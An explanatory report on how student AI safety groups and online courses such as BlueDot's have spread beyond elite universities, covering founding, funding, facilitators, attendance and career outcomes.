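# How student AI safety groups spread beyond elite English-speaking universities

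## What a student AI safety group does and where the model began

A student AI safety group is a university club where students learn about the risks of advanced AI and some get help finding work on reducing them. AI safety here means research and policy work to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, including catastrophe. A typical group runs a discussion course for beginners each term, a reading group or research projects for those who have finished it, and talks and social events. Hardly any groups existed at the start of the 2020s. By 2024 there were about 70, many of which grew out of student clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good.

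### One student's path

MIT AI Alignment, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is one of the earlier groups. Suppose a first-year student there saw a mailing-list notice in September 2026 for an introductory fellowship. Despite its name, the fellowship is a course, usually unpaid, in which small groups read and discuss set texts over several weeks.

MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* describes an eight-week program in which sections of about ten fellows meet weekly in the club's office with two facilitators, more experienced members who lead the discussion. The club provides dinner and assigns no work outside the meetings. Anyone may apply, though MIT students get preference and a background in machine learning helps. MIT AI Alignment's spring syllabus, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), starts with how neural networks learn and how fast AI is improving. It then covers how a system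 can end up pursuing something its makers did not want, along with technical and policy responses.

Fellows can apply for membership. The application form is partly technical and takes about an hour, and the club's board decides case by case. Members can use computing power and have access to the office day and night, and they meet weekly to discuss current research. Between semesters, the club and a local partner organisation run a bootcamp where students who know some Python and linear algebra learn to reproduce published machine-learning papers.

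The next steps are off campus. A common one is SPAR, a training programme that matches beginners with research mentors. Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR, reported 6,000 applications for its latest round and expected to take well over 500 people, so roughly one applicant in eleven or twelve gets a place.

Most fellows stop long before this. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, organisers at Georgia Tech, a public university in Atlanta, estimated that fewer than 20% of their fellows become engaged members, while over 90% of their engaged members and organisers are former fellows. The course therefore catches nearly everyone who later matters to the club, together with a good many who will not. (The 90% is less striking than it looks wherever a club makes the course its normal way in, as MIT's does.)

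It is harder to establish whether the course changes anyone's plans. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, Lucy and Josh, who founded the group at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver, describe asking participants to rate anonymously, on a five-point scale, their intention to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The mean was 3.41 among 22 people at the first session and 3.69 among 16 at the last, and the median did not change. The small rise in the mean may only reflect who answered the second survey. If the six people missing from it had averaged about 2.7 in the first, the mean would have risen that much even if nobody who stayed had changed their mind. About seven former participants now work in AI safety, and the founders guess that the group influenced some of those decisions.

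### What a new group needs

A new group needs a founder, a syllabus, facilitators, a room, a little money, and someone to take over when the founder graduates. Outsiders can easily supply some of these but can do very little to supply the rest.

The syllabus is easy to get because good reading lists are free online. In 2022, the organisers at Harvard and MIT had plenty of research students available, but still thought that a syllabus written from scratch would have been much worse than the existing one. The UBC founders used an online textbook, the AI Safety Atlas. They liked its consistent difficulty, although a couple of students wanted a wider range of viewpoints.

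Money is nearly as easy to bring to a new university, and a modest group needs little of it. The UBC group's budget came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, and most of it went on plain dinners at 10 to 13 Canadian dollars a head. Seven dinners for each of the 32 people accepted onto the group's first course would cost about 2,200 to 2,900 Canadian dollars. The sums at the early, famous groups could be much larger. The Washington Post's *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023, republished by the Anchorage Daily News) described an Open Philanthropy fellowship that paid undergraduate leaders up to $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 a year for group expenses.

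Facilitators are scarcer. In autumn 2022 Harvard and MIT ran 13 sections of their beginners' course, and all but one of the people leading their reading groups had done research on the subject. At UBC, only one participant from the first term wanted to facilitate in the second. The group also had nobody to lead a proper policy course, so it ran a drop-in reading group instead, which averaged about five people. Volunteers elsewhere can fill part of the gap by leading discussions over video. A coding course requires more expertise. UBC's depended on a doctoral student in computer science who could debug other people's work, although he thought anyone who had completed the exercises and knew the software well could do the job.

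A donor can rent an office for a group, but only people inside the university can get it a free classroom every week. Lucy and Josh chose not to register as an official club because of the paperwork, and then struggled to find venues all year. MIT's group lost far more of its fellows in 2022 than Harvard's did. The organisers suspected this was partly because MIT's sections met in scattered classrooms while Harvard's had a permanent office, but they also blamed a late start and a possible local dislike of reading groups.

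People outside a university cannot supply a group's founder. *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring* (2026) announced a search for founders at American universities, led by Jason Chin and Thomas Rodskog, and explains why so few come forward unprompted. A founder must have heard of AI safety at a university with no group to teach it, and must know that help exists. The founder must then work long hours and become "the AI safety person" on campus, usually alone. Chin and Rodskog offer to help find co-founders, build a website and plan the first term, and to lend experienced organisers who would take over some of the work. But they screen candidates for commitment, knowledge, initiative and free time, which candidates must already have.

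Outsiders can introduce likely founders to the idea of starting a group. The UBC pair had noticed that their university had no AI safety community, but starting one came to seem feasible at a three-day workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area in May 2024, where they met organisers from other campuses.

A group also has to find successors among its own members, and it has little time to do so. The UBC founders began in their final undergraduate year. They recommend approaching the keenest members individually, well before the summer, and having every organiser write a description of their job. An outside mentor can provide a template for these descriptions.

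### Origins in effective altruism clubs

The fellowship format is older than student AI safety groups. Harvard's effective altruism club had run such a course since about 2012, and in 2018 it rebuilt the course so that other clubs could copy it. The new version lasted nine weeks, with about an hour of reading and an hour of discussion over dinner each week, and came with a free folder of materials and a handover document. In the first year, 43 of the 45 fellows finished. Within two semesters, clubs at several universities, including MIT, Duke, Stanford and the University of Houston, had adopted the course.

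The AI safety syllabus came from Cambridge in England. A group there met to discuss technical papers, but newcomers could not follow and left, and regulars got used to explaining the same basics repeatedly. Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, put together an ordered set of readings. The local effective altruism group first tried it in 2021 on organisers from other places and soon taught it online. By spring 2022, at least nine university groups were running a local version, including those at Oxford, Cambridge, Harvard, MIT, Stanford and Georgia Tech.

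Separate AI safety clubs followed. *The Tree of Life* (2022), Gabriel Mukobi's post announcing Stanford AI Alignment, describes how Stanford's effective altruism club had been shifting towards AI for a year, with guest dinners, retreats and a reading group. The new group planned to recruit widely and move the most promising students into more demanding activities. Harvard's group started in spring 2022. A year later The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper, reported that it had 35 members from Harvard and MIT and roughly 50 other students in its fellowship.

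These first groups had resources that a new group cannot expect. In autumn 2022 the Harvard and MIT course drew over 230 applicants and enrolled about 130, of whom about 60 were still attending near the end of term. More than a dozen organisers spent over ten hours a week on the course, an office and two retreats.

The connection with effective altruism brought money, experienced people and critics. The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru told The Washington Post that the movement had hijacked the conversation about AI and drawn attention away from harms already happening, such as racist algorithms in mortgage lending. Paul Edwards, who helped teach a Stanford class on human extinction, complained that club members bypassed the academic world by learning from online forums, where comments from fellow enthusiasts took the place of expert review. Because a club can import its syllabus, it doesn't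 need a professor. This is a large part of why the format spreads so easily, but it also means that faculty may never check what the club teaches.

Effective altruism institutions were the first to support the groups. The Centre for Effective Altruism had been mentoring AI safety organisers alongside its usual ones, and by the end of 2023 it was planning to move this work into an independent body. Covarrubias (2023), in *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support*, argued that AI safety groups needed technical training and a different way of presenting themselves, and that a public identity outside effective altruism would help reach organisers with no ties to it. Kairos took up this work in mid-2024, mainly through Pathfinder, a programme that funds and mentors organisers.

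### The 2022 case for copying the model

In a 2022 post titled "AI safety university groups: a promising opportunity", an organiser at Georgia Tech argued for spreading the model. The organiser knew of only 16 university groups with substantial AI safety activities at the time, compared with more than 80 effective altruism groups. The organiser reasoned that the field needs many more people and that students are still choosing careers, but that most of them, including most of those interested in AI, have never heard of AI safety, and a reading group can introduce them to it with few resources.

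The post's main example was Georgia Tech, whose effective altruism club was only months old when it ran the course for 33 people in early 2022. About 30 of them had no previous contact with the club, and by the end about 15 planned to work in AI safety. The post concluded that a group needed neither an established effective altruism presence nor an organiser at a top university for computer science or policy.

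The post suggested that a student with no time, or nobody to lead discussions, could simply publicise an online course taught by somebody else to the university's computer science students. That might take one person with access to a mailing list a couple of hours, and it removes the need for facilitators, a room and most of the money. The post also gave reasons for holding back. A clumsy introduction can make the subject sound absurd, and excitement about powerful AI can lead students to build it faster. Some would-be organisers would do more good by developing their own technical skills.

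The evidence was thin for so general a conclusion. Fifteen people said they planned to enter the field, but they might not do so, and the other examples were Oxford and Imperial College London. Georgia Tech is itself among the leading American universities for computing. Its group has lasted, though. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* reports more than 15 members placed in AI safety roles in one academic year, which the organisers call an outlier. They emphasise spotting promising people during the fellowship and having experienced organisers spend time with them one to one, which other groups cannot get from shared materials.

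### What organisers of 13 groups agreed on

In 2024, organisers from 13 groups pooled their experience in a guide. Seven groups wrote retrospectives, and about 15 organisers voted on a list of claims at a workshop. The guide calls its conclusions rough early guesses, and most of its contributors came from groups that had done well.

They agreed, by nine votes to two, that fellows should do the reading during the session, because many will not do it at home. Meetings therefore run longer, so groups need to provide dinner and have a reliable room. They also agreed, again by nine votes to two, that groups should accept fewer than half of applicants to the beginners' course. The guide adds that this assumes a large enough pool of applicants, and many new groups will not have one. UBC accepted 32 of 58 applicants in its first term, and only 26 people applied in its second.

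Nearly all the organisers now wanted groups to mention catastrophic risk openly in their publicity, whereas the 2022 post had advised leaving "existential risk" out of advertisements to look more mainstream. UBC's experience supports the organisers' view. The founders there advertised a broad definition of AI safety that included bias and deepfakes, attracted members who mainly cared about those issues, and spent the year arguing over what the club was for.

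They split almost evenly on whether a group should avoid altering the standard syllabus much, which leaves anyone taking it to another country without a clear answer. They also disagreed about research projects, with seven in favour and five against. Projects need capable mentors, and where a campus has none, the guide recommends sending members to outside programmes such as SPAR. They agreed that local culture matters a good deal (an air of exclusivity helps on some campuses and does harm on others) and that finding successors is a serious problem even for established groups.

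Later advice made the model look harder to copy. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups*, which drew on the next organisers' workshop, urged groups to prioritise graduate students and skilled researchers because powerful AI may arrive too soon for beginners to contribute. The organisers of the 13 groups had already found graduate students hard to attract, and a university with few doctoral students in computing could hardly follow the advice. Kairos, however, is now putting more into university groups because it thinks the most promising people in its programmes start doing useful work within five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it once estimated. This is Kairos's own estimate for its best participants, so it is weak evidence about the typical fellow.

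### How "elite" depends on the comparison

An elite university is roughly one that is highly selective and highly ranked, but there is no agreed cutoff. Chin and Rodskog count groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities, and the schools they most want to reach include Duke and the University of Pennsylvania as well as Ohio State and Howard. A new group at Duke would fill a gap by their standard, though by most others it would be one more group at an elite university.

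The word "elite" is even less precise abroad. A group at the École normale supérieure in Paris, or at one of the Indian Institutes of Technology, would be far removed from Harvard, Stanford and Oxford, yet its members would have passed some of the most competitive entrance exams in the world. A university can also rank highly without being selective. Students have started a group at the University of Buenos Aires, Argentina's best-known university, which admits school leavers without a competitive entrance exam.

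A large, highly ranked university can still have few connections to the AI safety field. UBC has more than 60,000 students, a strong computer science department and a ranking near the top in Canada. But the founders of its AI safety group found no professors clearly working on AI safety, no significant AI safety organisation in the city, and no former members in prominent jobs to point to as examples.

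## Founding groups at more North American universities

A campus usually gets an AI safety group because one student there decides to start it. Chin and Rodskog think too few students reach that decision, so in July 2026 they launched the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, with funding from Kairos, to find more who will. Students with no local group mostly learn about the available support by spending a long time reading online forums, attending a conference or talking to someone already involved. Students who don't hear about it in these ways may never consider starting a group, even if they would be good at it.

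Chin and Rodskog call the existence of many such students their central bet. There is little evidence for it, since hardly anyone had looked for founders before. They name one precedent, a group at the California Institute of Technology that their adviser Tzu Kit Chan helped start. They also cite a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which university groups were the most common influence on careers. But the survey covered people who had entered the field, so it cannot show how many group members never did. Many of the groups were also probably effective altruism clubs, which far outnumbered AI safety clubs at the time.

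### From a referral to an application

The organisers start their search online, looking through LinkedIn, Twitter, Reddit and the chat servers where people discuss AI safety. They also ask friends and forum readers for names, and want referrals even when success is unlikely. Students with no interest in AI safety can also help by posting a notice in a campus group chat or introducing a friend.

A candidate then books a 20-minute call that needs no preparation, in which the organisers judge whether the student could run a successful group. The call is short enough that the organisers can speak to many unsuitable people, but it can give only a rough idea of whether someone will still be running the group in February. Students who pass get deadlines and help with the first preparations until they apply to Pathfinder, Kairos's programme for organisers. The help can continue through the autumn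 for the most promising groups.

In 2026, students had at most twelve days to take the call, look for a co-founder and apply. The Initiative announced its search on July 16, and Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* listed a deadline of July 28 and a first meeting on August 7. Each organiser has to complete a separate application form, which takes about an hour and includes two recorded answers.

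Groups that miss the autumn attract fewer applicants because interest falls later in the academic year. Applications for the new UBC group's beginners' course fell by slightly more than half in its second term. Georgia Tech's well-established group had a similar drop, from 244 applications for its technical and policy courses in autumn 2025 to 115 in the spring.

### Which universities the Initiative wants to reach

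The Initiative counts 37 groups in the American top 100 and estimates that about 200,000 students attend top-30 universities without one. Few of those students would ever join. At UBC, which has more than 60,000 students, about 50 people took part in the group's programmes in the first year. At that rate, new groups serving 200,000 students would enrol about 170 people a year.

The Initiative's list of 36 priority schools includes 15 private research universities, among them Duke, the University of Pennsylvania (Penn), Johns Hopkins and Howard, a historically Black university in Washington. Another 10 are public universities, most of them very large, such as Ohio State and Texas A&M. The other 11 are small colleges, including Williams, Swarthmore and Spelman, a historically Black women's college in Atlanta. The list therefore doesn't simply follow rank. If "top 100" refers to the usual ranking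 of research universities, which leaves out small colleges, at least 38 of the 63 top-100 universities without a group are not on the list.

One design is unlikely to suit all 36. Ohio State has large computing departments with mailing lists and doctoral students who could lead a course. Williams has about 2,000 students, so at UBC's participation rate it would have one or two participants a year. Small residential colleges may well do better because word spreads quickly, but a group there would probably fill only one discussion table and would be at risk whenever two people graduated.

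Some of the schools could share a group or join a neighbour's. Harvey Mudd, Pomona and Claremont McKenna are next to each other in southern California. Emory and Spelman are in Atlanta, where Georgia Tech's group describes itself as the city's biggest AI safety organisation and admits people from outside the university. Directing students there might achieve much of what two new clubs would, while taking far less of organisers' time.

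In July 2026 the Initiative still listed the University of California, Davis, among the schools without a group, although a student had already tried to start one there. The student had sought founding members for autumn 2025 through a web page jokingly titled *Joe Carlsmith Heartthrob Club*, after a philosopher who writes about AI risk. Either the group was never established or the Initiative had not heard of it, in which case its count of 37 may be slightly low.

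The AI Safety Seeding Initiative began with the United States because its organisers know American campuses and have limited time. It told a reader that it would take referrals from other countries and was moving towards working globally.

### What Pathfinder gives a new group

Pathfinder grew out of the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Fieldbuilder Support Program*, a smaller mentoring scheme. It lasted three weeks and gave organisers at least three meetings with an experienced mentor, who helped them write a plan for the semester. For a completely new group, the Centre asked for two organisers who could each give at least five to seven hours a week, but it still encouraged people to apply alone because a few had succeeded that way. After the programme moved to Kairos in 2024, most participants kept their mentors for the whole semester. Kairos eventually said it had supported organisers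 at more than 35 universities.

Organisers at that time had to seek funding separately, usually from Open Philanthropy. In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its funding programme for university groups and passed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos. It said that organisers had benefited from more active support and that Kairos was better placed to give it. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) describes the combined programme, which offers mentoring and funding through one application.

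Applicants to Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship* can be anywhere in the world, but they must already know enough to explain the main concerns about AI risk to a beginner. Each fellow gets a mentor, who has typically run a group for at least a year. Kairos asks mentors to hold three weekly one-hour calls at the start and less frequent ones afterwards. The early calls matter most because founders have to choose a syllabus, find rooms and advertise within a few weeks.

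A group first receives $500, which would feed a course of 32 people for about two weeks at the price of UBC's plain dinners. This lets the group start while the fellow and mentor draft a longer budget. Most groups are not legal entities, so a non-profit acts as their fiscal sponsor. The organisers spend from a card with a limit instead of receiving a grant into a personal bank account, which spares students some tax trouble. Some graduate students can also get a stipend, but undergraduates cannot, although Open Philanthropy once paid them too.

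### How far the programme reaches

In autumn 2025 Pathfinder had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries, according to Kairos, so at least 37 of those universities had only one fellow. Some of these fellows will have had colleagues who did not apply, but many groups still appear to depend on very few people.

By September 2026 Kairos was supporting more than 100 organisers a semester, up from 15 when it began. Growth in the number of groups is less clear. In autumn 2025 Kairos wrote that the worldwide network had grown from a few dozen groups to nearly 100, and its *Head of Groups* job advertisement gave the same figure a year later. Kairos may have reused the sentence, or most of the new fellows may have joined existing groups, in which case the programme has done more to strengthen groups than to start new ones.

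Funding is growing faster. Kairos had distributed more than $1.4 million in grants to groups by autumn 2025, and it has $9.5 million for them over the next two years. An equal split among 100 groups would give each $47,500 a year, but Kairos will not split the money equally, and some may go to central services. It plans to start groups at more top universities and to pay regional organisers who would each serve several campuses. These organisers could stay in their jobs after student founders graduate.

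Two readers of Kairos's announcement raised concerns about the expansion. One thought Kairos was taking on too many new projects at once. The other asked how it would keep the people it trains from helping AI companies move faster. This reader imagined that AI progress needs one safety researcher for every nine researchers who make systems more capable, and that high salaries attract plenty of the second group. A shortage of safety researchers would then limit progress, so training more of them could speed it up.

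An organiser at another university replied that safety research is more neglected than capabilities research, so even accidentally training one capabilities researcher for each safety researcher would probably be worthwhile. The organiser added that Kairos screens for motivation and also supports policy work. This doesn't fully answer the objection, which would hold even if every trainee did safety work. Neither side offered evidence on whether that work mainly restrains AI companies or also makes their products easier to sell, which is the central question.

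### A lapsed group restarts at Penn

The clearest early result of the Seeding Initiative is at Penn, one of its priority schools. In August 2026, Hazem and galchen2 (2026) announced in *Help (re)start AI Safety at UPenn!* that two students about to begin their second year were reviving a group that had been quite active until late 2024. The students had two mentors and were starting Pathfinder. Hazem thanked Rodskog and the Initiative for pushing them to begin.

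Hazem already had ties to the network, though. In *Help revive EA at UPenn*, Hazem had earlier announced the revival of Penn's effective altruism club, which had been inactive since spring 2024. People at effective altruism conferences had also encouraged Hazem to restart the AI safety group. The Initiative seems to have given a useful push to someone who already knew about the subject and the available support. That is helpful, but it does not yet show that the Initiative can find founders the network would otherwise have missed.

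Penn is also an easier place to start than most. *Help (re)start AI Safety at UPenn!* describes a university with an AI major, a research centre for trustworthy AI that ran a summer reading group, and an active effective altruism club to recruit from. Even so, the earlier group had stopped, and the organisers do not explain why. In August they were still trying to regain its email account, Slack workspace and data. Without these, new organisers lose the list of past attendees, which may be the most valuable thing a dormant club has.

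A listing for Safe AI @ Penn, which appears to be the old group, still describes a club of 20 to 50 members that discusses research papers weekly. Anyone counting groups from university directories would have counted Penn throughout the gap.

Even someone enthusiastic and experienced at a nearby college can fail to find founders for new groups. In the comments on the restart announcement, a commenter who appears to be Hazem reported trying and failing to find founders for effective altruism groups at four other colleges around Philadelphia, including Swarthmore, which is also on the Initiative's list.

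### A first year in Vancouver

After the workshop persuaded them to try founding a group at UBC, Lucy and Josh joined the Fieldbuilder Support Program, which helped them plan the year and apply for money. They built a website in less than a day. They found two more organisers by asking around at events, in chat groups and at the effective altruism club, though most people they asked knew nobody suitable.

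Early in the autumn, the founders held a launch event with homemade sandwiches, though they were not sure of funding. More than 50 people came. Three offered to volunteer, and two of them later joined the core team. Social events that year averaged more than 30 people. The founders had hoped to get one to three students excited, but by the end of the year the group had 12 people in its leadership and more than 150 on Slack.

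The organizers' most effective publicity by far was notices in departmental newsletters, which were fairly easy to arrange. Stalls at two club fairs collected about 100 names but took a long time and often missed the most promising students. An outsider could help with the newsletters, since the work is mostly writing a short notice and emailing the right member of staff.

The effect on careers is much less certain. Josh had hoped that good arguments would be enough to change students' career plans, because students often think little about what they will do after university. The group's survey found little change in plans, and the group's attempts to get beginners doing projects failed. Nobody completed the optional project in the first term's reading break, and only two people came to a one-day event the week before final exams. Josh suspects that the lack of local jobs and well-known alumni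 makes careers in AI safety seem out of reach, and that some students have family or money worries that rule out a risky choice.

The founders also aimed for the group to lead at least four people to work in AI safety within two years. At least four former participants now do, though not necessarily because of the group. One of the group's best-connected attendees already had research experience when Lucy met him by chance at a dance class.

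The group still struggled to find rooms and successors, but it got unplanned practice for the handover when Lucy spent the second term on a fellowship in London. The remaining organisers managed because each programme had its own lead. New groups could also appoint a lead for each programme before anyone leaves, if they can find enough people, but few will attract 12 organisers in a year.

### Georgia Tech after four years

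Gaurav Sett founded Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative in 2022, and it now has a ten-member board. Georgia Tech's news office reported in April 2026 that more than 70 students take part in the group's fellowship each semester. This is consistent with the organisers' own numbers, which average about 71 students a semester. They accepted about 80 people in the autumn, about 58 of them students, and 89 in the spring, 84 of them students.

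Undergraduates made up less than a third of those accepted by the Georgia Tech group in the autumn and just over half in the spring. The rest were master's and doctoral students and people from outside the university, and many attended online. A group at a large technical university can recruit people much closer to a job than first-year students, so Georgia Tech is a poor guide to what a new club at a small college should expect.

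*Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* reports that the policy groups ended at about 85% of their starting size, but the technical groups at only 50%. The organisers now suggest starting a technical group with 10 to 12 people so that five or six remain at the end. They are also considering moving the reading into the sessions, as UBC did from the start.

The organisers have had trouble finding work for people who finish. They set up six research projects with themselves as mentors and expect only two to yield something publishable. They also ran self-study groups for machine-learning engineering, with help on request, but only two of the roughly 40 participants still work with the club. UBC's version met in person for four hours a week, with dinner and a doctoral student on hand. It kept most of its 15 participants, but they covered little of the material. The two cases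 suggest that meeting regularly in person keeps people coming to a hard course, but that this takes more expert time than most new groups have.

The organisers credit individual conversations with much of their success in placing members, and the leaders have about four a week with newcomers. One student had dinner with an organiser, joined the team within a week or so and is now chief of staff at METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. But the organisers also say that almost everyone who went on to competitive fellowships had shown an interest in AI safety early. The club may be better at finding and helping people who are already interested than at persuading others, and a new group at a smaller or less technical university will have fewer such people to find.

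The group's success has also made university support easier to get. After meeting about eight professors, it was given a free conference room, and at least six faculty members said they would contribute to a planned research centre. UBC's founders had less time and fewer sympathetic professors, and found it difficult to approach faculty in this way. A new group therefore depends partly on how sympathetic the university's staff already are, although a group that lasts can win some of them over.

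### Clubs at less selective universities

Groups at universities that admit most of their applicants have left much less documentation. George Mason University in Virginia has an AI Safety and Governance Club, whose campus page lists 23 members, six officers and six events. A similar page for the SAFEAI club at the University of Arizona lists five members, two officers and no events.

These numbers are a weak guide to how active a club is. They count students who have joined through a university website, where UBC's group would not appear because it never registered. Arizona's club may be new, dormant or organised elsewhere. George Mason's looks like a working club of modest size, with about one officer for every four members, so it would be at serious risk if several officers graduated together.

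Purdue, a large public university in Indiana known for engineering, has a busier group. In September 2026 AI Safety Purdue (2026) was holding weekly socials and taking applications for general, technical and policy programmes, with a notice on the computer science department's website. Chin and Rodskog also name the groups at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Boston University as strong groups outside the highest-ranked universities. All three are large research universities, so they are better evidence that a group can manage without a famous name than that it can manage without a big computing department.

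## Online courses for students without a local group

Students who have no AI safety group at their university, and do not want to start one, can take much the same beginners' course online, usually from BlueDot Impact, a non-profit in London. Campus clubs also use BlueDot's material. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* describes how Georgia Tech's organisers condensed a BlueDot course into their fellowship and taught it to 16 groups of six to eight students in a year. Online students can read similar texts and discuss them with similar people, but they still have no local club.

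### From a Cambridge reading list to BlueDot Impact

Richard Ngo's reading list for newcomers in Cambridge became an online course in January 2021. Ngo and another researcher, Evan Hubinger, each taught five people for seven weeks. All ten led AI safety groups elsewhere, and the organisers wanted them to lead discussions in later rounds. Cambridge's effective altruism group opened the second round to everyone that summer. The main organiser expected about 50 applications and received about 260, perhaps partly because many people were under lockdown. The group accepted 168 applicants and found 28 facilitators.

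The organisers named the course AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI that could match people at most intellectual work. *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* (Ngo, 2021) set out the syllabus for the next round. Three weeks covered why advanced AI might pursue goals its makers did not intend and what could happen if it did, three covered technical research, and one covered governance. People new to machine learning could attend a lecture beforehand, and everyone could do a project afterwards. A few participants in the summer round had found the readings abstract and wanted more about current systems.

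The team that ran the course founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022 to work only on courses. Most newcomers now start with the course described in BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, which covers how fast AI is advancing, what drives companies and governments, what could go wrong and how a participant might help. Most of the technical material has moved to a separate 30-hour course, and BlueDot Impact expects applicants for it to know roughly how language models are trained. A separate governance course takes 40 hours, according to BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance*.

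AGI Strategy takes 25 hours, spread over five weeks, or five days for people who can clear a week. The original course in 2021 took about as many hours before the final project, with two hours of reading and a 90-minute discussion each week for seven weeks. BlueDot has since dropped that project and now offers a separate project course.

Getting into these courses has become harder. The organisers accepted just under two-thirds of applicants in summer 2021 and about three-quarters in 2022. BlueDot now rejects more than half, according to BlueDot Impact's *Is the AGI strategy course right for you*, and favours people who are already applying for roles, going to events, building things or writing, though an isolated student may have no events to go to. BlueDot directs people who haven't yet thought seriously about the risks to a two-hour introduction they can take alone, and anyone can read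 the main course's materials without applying.

BlueDot's courses have stayed free, although it considered charging in 2024. Jones (2024), in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, reports that the maximum people would pay ranged from $85 to $2,000, and that several strong candidates said any cost would be an obstacle. Students and civil servants were especially likely to say so. Donors fund the courses instead, including Open Philanthropy, whose *BlueDot Impact General Support* (2024) records a grant of about £3.9 million over two years.

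### What each part does in place of a club

A campus club can reach students through a departmental newsletter or a stall, but students usually have to find an online course themselves. Most people on BlueDot's March 2024 course came through referrals, and its paid advertising did poorly. A later attempt at advertising on LinkedIn was still expensive, at about £228 for each applicant BlueDot accepted (Jones, 2024, *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*). Most people who took the early courses had already read a book or some blog posts about AI safety. An online course therefore works well for attracting people who are already curious, but it will miss many of the students a newsletter would reach.

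The online course can group students with similar experience more easily than most campuses can. Accepted students enter the times they are free each week, and software looks for groups that share a two-hour slot and have similar experience. In 2021 the organisers did this partly by hand, ranking participants by their knowledge of AI safety, their skill in machine learning and their career stage, then grouping people who ranked close together. A club with 15 members can't do much of this, and may have to put a first-year student in the same group as a doctoral student.

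The weekly call serves most of the purposes of an in-person campus discussion. Participants spend about three hours reading and writing, then meet about eight others on Zoom for two hours, partly in smaller breakout rooms where they may have to explain an idea to each other. Many participants have said the meeting mattered because it made them do the reading. Campus organisers mostly prefer to have fellows read during the session instead.

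A campus without any AI safety researchers most obviously lacks a facilitator, and BlueDot can supply one from anywhere. Finding facilitators took money and time, however. The Cambridge organisers offered them $1,000 for two to three hours a week over eight weeks, and in 2022 were still recruiting them through last-minute messages to people they knew. BlueDot later tested candidates in a mock discussion and hired teaching fellows to lead five to ten groups each.

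Projects were difficult to run online at first. Only 17% of participants submitted one in the February 2023 alignment course, but 36% did in March 2024 and 50% in June 2024. Jones thinks the June improvement came from keeping each group together, setting weekly goals and providing templates for proposals and write-ups. Participants still wanted more help with code, and some got little from their group's comments because the others worked in different areas. A campus with a willing doctoral student could offer better help with code and more useful comments.

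BlueDot gives a certificate to people who complete the course. In March 2024, completing it meant attending almost every discussion, or attending most of them and submitting a reasonable project. The certificate gives an employer some evidence of persistence, though a club organiser who has worked with a student for a year could say far more in a reference.

### Friends, rooms and a visible presence

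The Cambridge organisers thought local discussions were probably better for conveying ideas accurately and building a community. They had been preparing a larger course in Cambridge when the pandemic led them to take applications online instead. When planning later rounds, they expected most cities to have too few interested people and good facilitators for a local group.

Online courses have found it hard to add a social side. The summer 2021 course had nearly 200 participants and facilitators, but its two online socials drew about ten people each. A typical social event at UBC's new group drew about three times as many, although the group's programmes were much smaller. BlueDot also had little success with online coworking sessions in 2024. Some participants make lasting contacts, and a few groups in March 2024 arranged to meet in person, but meeting in person depends on participants living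 near each other.

Membership of an online group can also be unstable. BlueDot received 1,052 requests to switch groups during its March 2024 course. Switching lets someone with an exam or a late shift attend another session that week, but it also means meeting strangers. Jones considers it worth the disruption. In June some groups became so small that BlueDot broke them up and moved the remaining members, which annoyed several of them. The five-day version of AGI Strategy gives people even less time to get to know one another.

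Members of a club with its own room can drop in without a reason. BlueDot's alumni have tried to reproduce this with a permanent Zoom link, and BlueDot Impact's *Launching the Technical AI Safety Club* says somebody will usually be there, whether it is afternoon in Berlin or 11 p.m. in Sydney. This may suit course graduates who already want company while they study, but it won't attract students who would come to an in-person meeting only because dinner was served there.

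A student who takes an online course alone may learn as much as a club member. But without a club to put up posters in the computer science building, other students at that university are no more likely to hear about AI safety unless that student tells them.

BlueDot now also offers some in-person programmes. BlueDot Impact's *Programs* lists an eight-week fellowship in San Francisco that covers flights, housing and food. The next round runs from February 1 to March 26, 2027, during term at most universities in the northern hemisphere.

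### How many finish and what they do next

BlueDot's co-founder said about 75–80% of students complete its courses, compared with about 20% for large open online courses. Much of the gap may come from selection, since anyone can enrol in an open course on a whim. Campus fellowships are a fairer comparison, though each organiser has measured attendance differently.

| Course | Base | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
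| AGI Safety Fundamentals, summer 2021, online | 168 people accepted | 71% attended at least three-quarters of discussions |
| BlueDot alignment course, June 2024, online | Participants | 67% attended the eighth session |
| Harvard and MIT, autumn 2022, in person | About 130 people enrolled | About 46% still attending near the end |
| Georgia Tech technical groups, 2025–26, in person | Starting size | About 50% remained at the end |
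| Georgia Tech policy groups, 2025–26, in person | Starting size | About 85% remained at the end |

Online courses do not seem to lose more people than clubs do. But BlueDot selects motivated applicants worldwide, while clubs take many students who are only trying out the subject. BlueDot also removes people who miss two sessions in a row, and Jones does not say whether they are still counted in the total used to calculate the June figure.

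The evidence on careers is harder to interpret. After the summer 2021 course, participants put their chance of pursuing an AI safety career at 68% on average, up from 57.5% before it. Only 83 of the 168 participants answered, and if the rest did not change their minds, the average rise would be about five percentage points instead of ten. The survey also asked for both numbers at the end, so people had to remember what they used to think. The organisers preferred this because applicants have a reason to exaggerate their interest. UBC's anonymous survey, taken at the first and last sessions, avoided both the reliance on memory and the incentive to exaggerate, and found hardly any change.

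BlueDot later followed up on the 342 people it accepted for its 2022 alignment course. It judged that 18 of them (5%) were already working on AI safety when they applied and that 123 (37%) were doing so about full time by early 2024. The 342 include people who dropped out, so the percentages are not inflated by counting only graduates. However, BlueDot took the first number from application forms and the second from an alumni survey and a search of online profiles, which could have turned up work that a short application left out. BlueDot did not publish the survey's response rate, and no outside evaluator appears to have checked the results.

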